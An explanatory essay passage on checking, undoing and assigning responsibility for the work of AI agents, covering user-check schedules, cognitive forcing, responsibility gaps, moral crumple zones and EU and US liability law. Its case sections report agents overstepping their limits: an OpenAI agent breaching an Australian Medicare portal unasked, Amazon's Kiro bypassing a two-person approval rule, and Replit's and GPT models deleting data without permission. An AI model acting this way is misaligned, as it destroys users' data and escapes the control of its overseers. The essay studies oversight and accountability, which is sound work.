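An agent that reports only at the end may have built twenty steps on an early mistake, but one that stops after every step saves its user little work. Suppose a job has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has a 2% chance of going wrong. A check takes the user a minute and always reveals an error, after which the agent repeats everything since the last check. A stretch of *k* steps then takes (20*k* + 60)/0.98^*k* seconds on average, so the whole job takes:

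| Check after every | Average total time |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 41 minutes |
| 5 steps | 18 minutes |
| 10 steps | 16 minutes |
| 30 steps | 20 minutes |

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a more realistic model by watching eight people find and repair agents' mistakes. They then had 48 people work both with pauses placed by the model and with a single check at the end. The pauses reduced the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The time saved will shrink as agents make fewer errors.

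When a step can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the sales history, the schedule should include a pause even if that makes the job longer. The pause helps only if the person returning to the job can work out what has been happening.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and identified design patterns that include interruption and takeover. They point out that designers must still decide whether an interrupted agent should stop at once or finish its current step, and what should happen to half-completed work. A person who takes over doesn't learn from doing so whether the agent has stopped or what happened to its unfinished work. Six of Zhou's first eight participants said that being able to take over left them unsure when to check. In Grunde-McLaughlin's first study, one person read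 in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online basket and believed it, although the basket contained two.

Hospitals have better evidence on handovers, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on a programme at nine hospitals that taught junior doctors to cover the same points each time: how ill the patient is, a summary, what remains to be done, and what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% after the programme was introduced, although the study had no comparison hospitals. An agent could do something similar by listing its goal, its unfinished steps and anything it can't reverse, then having the user say what should happen next. That would take longer than clicking a button, so it makes most sense for long or risky jobs.

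### Undo and its limits

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an Undo button beside each reversible action, regular snapshots of the work, and a dry run that shows what would change. When an action can't be undone, the screen should make that clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up to a mistaken email.

According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an agent's change can be undone exactly only if someone saved the earlier state, the user has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In draft ratings of 203 tools that let agents change something, Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the others were stricter.

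Restoring a snapshot can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved version erased whatever someone else had written since. Merging the versions worked when the two sets of edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to choose between overlapping edits. If the shop owner restores yesterday's database, she gets the hotel's record back but loses today's orders.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also describes how an agent that has gone back to an earlier point may issue a payment again in slightly different words, which the bank will treat as a new request. The system therefore needs a separate record of what it has already done in the outside world.

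### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. In the best-known experiment, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Depending on the design, participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

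Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The forcing did particularly little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who most need help.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

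Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It did better than the what-if question, but not significantly better than no question. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were lower than the control group's. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction, so it is weak support for adding such questions to an agent's plans.

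Committing to an answer first is probably easiest when the answer is short. Before the agent shows its figure of 2,140 inactive customers, the shop owner could guess the number herself. If she guessed 300, she would have a reason to look at the list.

### Practice without the machine

Better interfaces don't preserve skills that people no longer use. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers regularly have people do the underlying work without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks, and enforce breaks. They also advise against output targets that reward quick approval. They suggest tracking how long reviewers take, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

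Aviation has been trying to keep people in control the longest. In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, an instructor at American Airlines, warned pilots against becoming "children of the magenta", after the colour of the route line on their displays, and urged them to turn the automation down when it was making their work harder. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised, but did not require, airlines to encourage flying by hand in suitable conditions, such as when workload is low, because flight data showed an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

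The guidance is sensible, but it is hard to tell how much it has achieved. It may also concentrate on the skill that holds up better, since Casner's airline pilots had more trouble with the mental work than with handling the aircraft. Similarly, the shop owner would benefit less from typing SQL from memory than from deciding which customers are inactive, predicting what deleting their records will affect, and then comparing her answer with the agent's.

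Rotating between days with and without AI may not be enough by itself to protect a skill. The Polish colonoscopy doctors in effect had such a rotation, and their unaided detection still fell, though the study can't establish that AI was the cause.

Giving hints is another way to keep people practising, and the guided tutor in Bastani's school trial avoided the harm the plain one caused. But hints can be less useful than full solutions for checking an AI's answers. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. An employer may therefore want to give hints to trainees and full solutions to whoever signs off the work.

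### The cost of friction

The main objection to most of these designs is that they slow people down, and people in a hurry switch them off. Many Claude Code users have already written rules to skip approvals. In Hossain's experiment, the best screen took 17 seconds longer than the plain one, which adds 28 minutes a day for someone who handles a hundred approvals. That user might well turn the screen off within a week.

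Defenders reply that designers can reserve friction for consequential choices. If only five of those hundred approvals get the slower screen, the added delay totals less than a minute and a half. Passi and Singh make a similar argument, describing the design problem as deciding when and where to add friction.

The reply is reasonable, but somebody has to identify the consequential choices. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules for when to request approval to records of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks. Asking before every action that changes something would have produced 1,895 requests, far fewer than asking about all 8,761 actions. A more sophisticated guard, based on how hard each action is to reverse and whether data is leaving the system, would have produced 1,904, so it saved no further interruptions. The invoice example shows why consequential choices are hard to identify, since sending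 a file to the auditor could be harmless or serious depending on what the agent had put in it.

Feng and colleagues want regulators to require some of these interface features, because a provider might otherwise drop them for convenience or after a test shows that users prefer a smoother product. They suggest starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer, and testing the effects on users in case a requirement backfires. Cookie banners show how this can happen. European privacy law led websites to ask for consent, and many people now click whichever button closes the banner.

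## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts through a person's tools

Suppose the shop owner's agent deletes the record of the hotel that buys from her every four years. The hotel had just paid a deposit for its next order, but the agent counted only completed orders as activity. The goods never arrive, and the hotel has to buy them elsewhere at a higher price. The owner clicked Approve, one company sold her the agent, and another may have trained the model inside it. Each can blame the loss on something one of the others did.

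People usually blame someone for harm only if she had control over what happened and either knew what she was doing or was careless in not knowing. These two conditions go back to Aristotle. The shop owner could have refused the deletion, but she saw only a count of 2,140 records and had no easy way to find the hotel among them. The company that sold her the agent knew that agents sometimes misread requests, but it had never heard of the hotel.

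### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out what it will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

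A learning machine has no such manual. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adapting to the movements of the people inside. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
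2. Manufacturers can't predict or control the particular actions of a machine that changes its own rules as it learns.
3. Operators often can't supervise it either, because it has more information than they do, works too fast, or is there because no expert was available.
4. So such machines sometimes do harm for which nobody is justly responsible.
5. People won't give these machines up, because fields such as medical diagnosis and traffic control need them.
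6. So society must find another way to deal with the harm, or else blame people who lacked control.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. The model inside a typical AI agent stays the same until its provider updates it, so the second step doesn't apply exactly as written. But what an agent does also depends on the request, the records it finds and the notes it has kept, and nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network how it will treat one hotel. So the provider is about as unable to predict a particular deletion as the lift manufacturer was to predict the executive's wait.

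The provider can still predict how often such losses will happen. Suppose one job in 100,000 destroys something valuable, and the provider's agents do ten million jobs a day. The provider should expect about a hundred losses a day, though it can't know whose they will be. These statistics matter because a company can be careless about a risk without knowing whom it will harm. Matthias dismisses them in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine won't make an error, which is true but doesn't excuse carelessness. If the provider expects these losses and doesn't save a copy before each deletion, people can judge that as they would any other human decision.

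### Blame, answerability and liability

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. One common reply is that the argument concerns blame, and that people can owe an explanation or compensation without being to blame:

| | What it involves | In the hotel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Deserving resentment or punishment for a wrong or careless act | The owner, if she ignored a warning; the provider, if it skipped an obvious safeguard |
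| Answerability | Owing an explanation and an effort to prevent a repeat | The owner to the hotel, and the provider to the owner |
| Liability | Having to pay for the harm | Probably the owner first, because the hotel's contract is with her |

The law already separates compensation from blame. An employer generally has to pay when an employee negligently injures someone at work, even if the employer chose and trained the employee well. Legislators could treat AI agents the same way, and the hotel would get its money whether or not anyone deserved blame. This is less satisfying when someone has died, because the family may want to know whether a person did wrong, and they can't learn that from a company's payment.

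Other critics look for blame earlier, in the decision to use the machine. Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point", though it is often the main point for someone harmed by an agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred whether the agent worked closely with a person or largely alone. They conclude that what people can know, see, stop or undo depends heavily on how someone set the agent up, as well as on the model. The incidents come from press reports that seldom describe the settings in detail, so this conclusion rests partly on the researchers' interpretation, but it suggests that the people who choose those settings bear some of the responsibility.

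A warning doesn't always move responsibility to the user. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an AI incident register, describes developers who reported that the model had deleted their files and databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of such risks. Developers who read the warning could have made backups, but they still had no more control over when the model would delete something, and OpenAI can hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen a danger it had described.

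A third group of philosophers accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that all of them need closing. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle down a hole because of a sandstorm and the radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and the public bears the cost. John Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps may even be welcome, because machines could relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option is wrong.

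Whether a gap in responsibility is tolerable depends largely on who bears the loss. New Zealand has paid for most accidental injuries from a public fund since 1974, and injured people generally can't sue for compensation. They get help without having to identify who was at fault, though companies that cause injuries may have less reason to prevent them. The hotel has no such fund, so if nobody is responsible for the deletion, it bears the loss caused by an agent it never chose to use.

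### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to avoid such gaps in 2018. They wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Like Matthias, they drew on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but they concluded that people can control a machine without directing it from moment to moment. Their test has two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

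Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The shop owner wants to keep any customer who is likely to come back, so her agent meets this condition if learning of the hotel's deposit would lead it to keep the record, even if she is asleep at the time. If the agent ignores deposits, it fails the condition even when she clicks Approve. The agent that used one fly to represent a whole group also failed, despite getting the right number, because the biologists had reasons to care about the method.

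Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The shop owner probably doesn't understand her agent well enough to qualify, though an engineer at the provider might.

The test explains why a person can lack control even with a confirmation box, and why a system can be under control even when nobody is watching it. It is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. An agent that favors carriers that pay its provider a commission responds well to the provider's reasons. Someone can say it fails the test only after deciding that the owner's reasons should count for more.

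The tracing requirement can also be too easy to meet. A company could train one employee to understand the system and name her as responsible, but give her no power to change it or delay its release. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority to act on what they find. They also say organisations that use agents should have a right to the records of any incident and to an independent review.

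### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and much of the early blame went to the operators the light had misled.

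The idea is that blame is misplaced, so showing that an operator was blamed is not enough to confirm it. Confirming it also requires comparing what she could have prevented with what others could have prevented.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking down and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road.

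The investigators also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones.

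In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it. But the company had made several decisions that left Herzberg's life dependent on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly. Elish's idea fits the distribution of criminal blame, since only Vasquez was convicted, better than it fits her conduct.

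**The Tesla verdict.** In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He testified that he had trusted the system to brake for obstacles. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

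In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed nearly three-quarters of the total award, though it bore one-third of the fault. Tesla blamed McGee and asked the court to throw out the verdict, but the trial judge refused in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

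McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since he was pressing the accelerator and accepted that he was at fault. But his case shows that a court can blame the person at the controls without excusing the company that influenced what he expected the car to do. That result took more than six years and a trial, and most people with a damaged database couldn't afford to take a claim that far.

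In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon assigned Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a fault. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's extensive access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

When the Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, Amazon called it "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual work. Employees quoted by the newspaper put more weight on the decision to let an agent resolve the problem without anyone intervening.

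Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to defend the product. Its explanation is still partly right, because an agent with narrower permissions couldn't have taken the service down. But "user error" suggests that one engineer made a mistake, when Amazon had decided what access engineers had and whether an agent could inherit it. Amazon later changed its rules to require a colleague's review for access to live systems. If Kiro had been at fault, the people responsible would also have worked at Amazon.

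When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin couldn't have made this improvement by writing clearer instructions, since he had already told the agent to change nothing.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In each of those cases, somebody was at least supposed to be supervising the machine. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the company took almost two months to notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from documents tabled in parliament:

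| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, gained access to public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |

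The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical records. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Marles compared the breach to someone climbing a fence that wasn't very high, and said the agent "wasn't asked to".

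This is close to the case Matthias predicted. One reason Matthias gave for a loss of control was that a software agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. OpenAI said publicly that its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is accurate, nobody at the company chose to break into the portal or knew it was happening.

Critics of OpenAI focus on the choices it made. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the company could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. He wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. In the same article, Dana McKay of RMIT University found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, since developers build these models to overcome obstacles.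 The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Disconnecting it would have made research on medical spending difficult, but OpenAI could have limited which sites the agent could reach or had someone watch its traffic.

Criminal law is hard to apply to the case. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, explained that an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality and can't have either in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it did. That would be very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did. This leaves a narrow responsibility gap, because a person who did the same thing deliberately could face charges, while a company whose agent did it might not.

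OpenAI's handling of the breach raises no such difficulty, because people handled it. Twenty-nine days passed between the internal record and the email to the tips address. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an official inquiry, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate, but OpenAI's later cooperation constructive. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. It also told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted that it was answerable without admitting to a crime.

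The government caused some of the delay. The review found that the government's incident procedures worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed for an event like this one, so officials were slow to see its wider importance. A weakness in the portal had also made the breach possible. Owners with weak security usually aren't to blame when someone breaks in, but a public agency owes people an explanation of how it protects their data.

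In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the breach, so the offence would make the people who decide how to test and restrict a model criminally liable. Courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable, and developers know most about that. The review notes that developers can best see how their models behave, and recommends considering compulsory reporting with deadlines.

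The offence isn't law yet. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked him in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The problem isn't limited to Australia. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have breached other companies during tests, and that nobody can yet say who is liable.

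### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

Making someone pay for harm prevents more of it if that person can avoid the harm cheaply, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued about accidents in 1970. Suppose again that one job in 100,000 goes badly wrong and destroys data worth $5,000, which makes the average loss five cents a job. The provider could prevent the loss by saving a copy first, for one cent a job. The shop owner could instead spend five minutes checking the list, which costs her $2.50 if her time is worth $30 an hour. If the provider has to pay for losses, it has a good reason to save copies. If the owner has to pay, she still has no reason to check, because checking costs fifty times the average loss. She could look for a provider that saves copies, if she can find out which ones do.

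The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the providers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them in their work, called deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

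As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with the two articles. The articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Responsibility is divided fairly well according to who has control, since only the provider can build a usable stop function and only the employer can give a supervisor enough time to use it. Article 26 also makes it harder to turn an untrained employee into a moral crumple zone, because the employer has to give her authority as well as the task. The weak point is assuming that suitable people with suitable tools will notice errors. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, and a legal duty to make people aware of automation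 bias won't remove that bias.

The rules also leave out most ordinary delegation. An agent that recommends which employees to dismiss counts as high-risk, but one that tidies a customer database normally doesn't. A breach can lead to a fine, but the fine doesn't compensate the hotel. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

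### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation and, for the first time, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

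Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or from what the software learns, as long as these are within their control. This comes close to answering Matthias's argument. The lift company couldn't avoid liability by showing that its product had changed its own behaviour, because the company had designed it to do so.

The directive protects only individuals, and it covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A family whose agent wipes its photographs could claim, but the shop owner couldn't claim for her customer records or the hotel for its more expensive replacement goods. Both businesses would have to rely on their contracts or prove negligence, which is hardest for the people who know least about how the agent works.

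Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, as in the Florida case against Tesla. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, and the court still has to work out who had control.

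### Whether an agent's contracts bind its user

An agent can also create obligations for its user. Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to reorder cleaning gloves, and it buys 3,000 pairs instead of 30. She would probably have to pay. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. The Act lets people cancel some orders they placed by mistake with a seller's automated system, but that rule was written for mistakes people make themselves, such as typing an extra zero. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to an agent that misreads its instructions.

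Companies can't easily avoid responsibility for their systems either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had misinformed them about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Courts sometimes release a party from a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but when software makes the trade, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered a case in which trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software and upheld the trades. That approach works when a person has written the pricing rule, but nobody wrote a rule that led the shop owner's agent to order 3,000 pairs.

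A 2024 United Nations model law offers a more suitable rule, under which the seller can't rely on the order if the owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. A supplier who has sold her 30 pairs every spring might well have to check with her before sending 3,000. But a model law has no force until a country adopts it.

It usually makes sense for the owner to bear the risk rather than the supplier, because she chose the agent and can set a spending limit, while the supplier sees only an order. The provider had more influence than either of them over how the agent interpreted her request, but it isn't a party to the sale. Her claim against the provider depends largely on its own terms of service, which often limit what a customer can recover to roughly what she paid in the past year. She could owe the supplier for 2,970 pairs of gloves she didn't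 want and recover only about a year's subscription fees from the provider.
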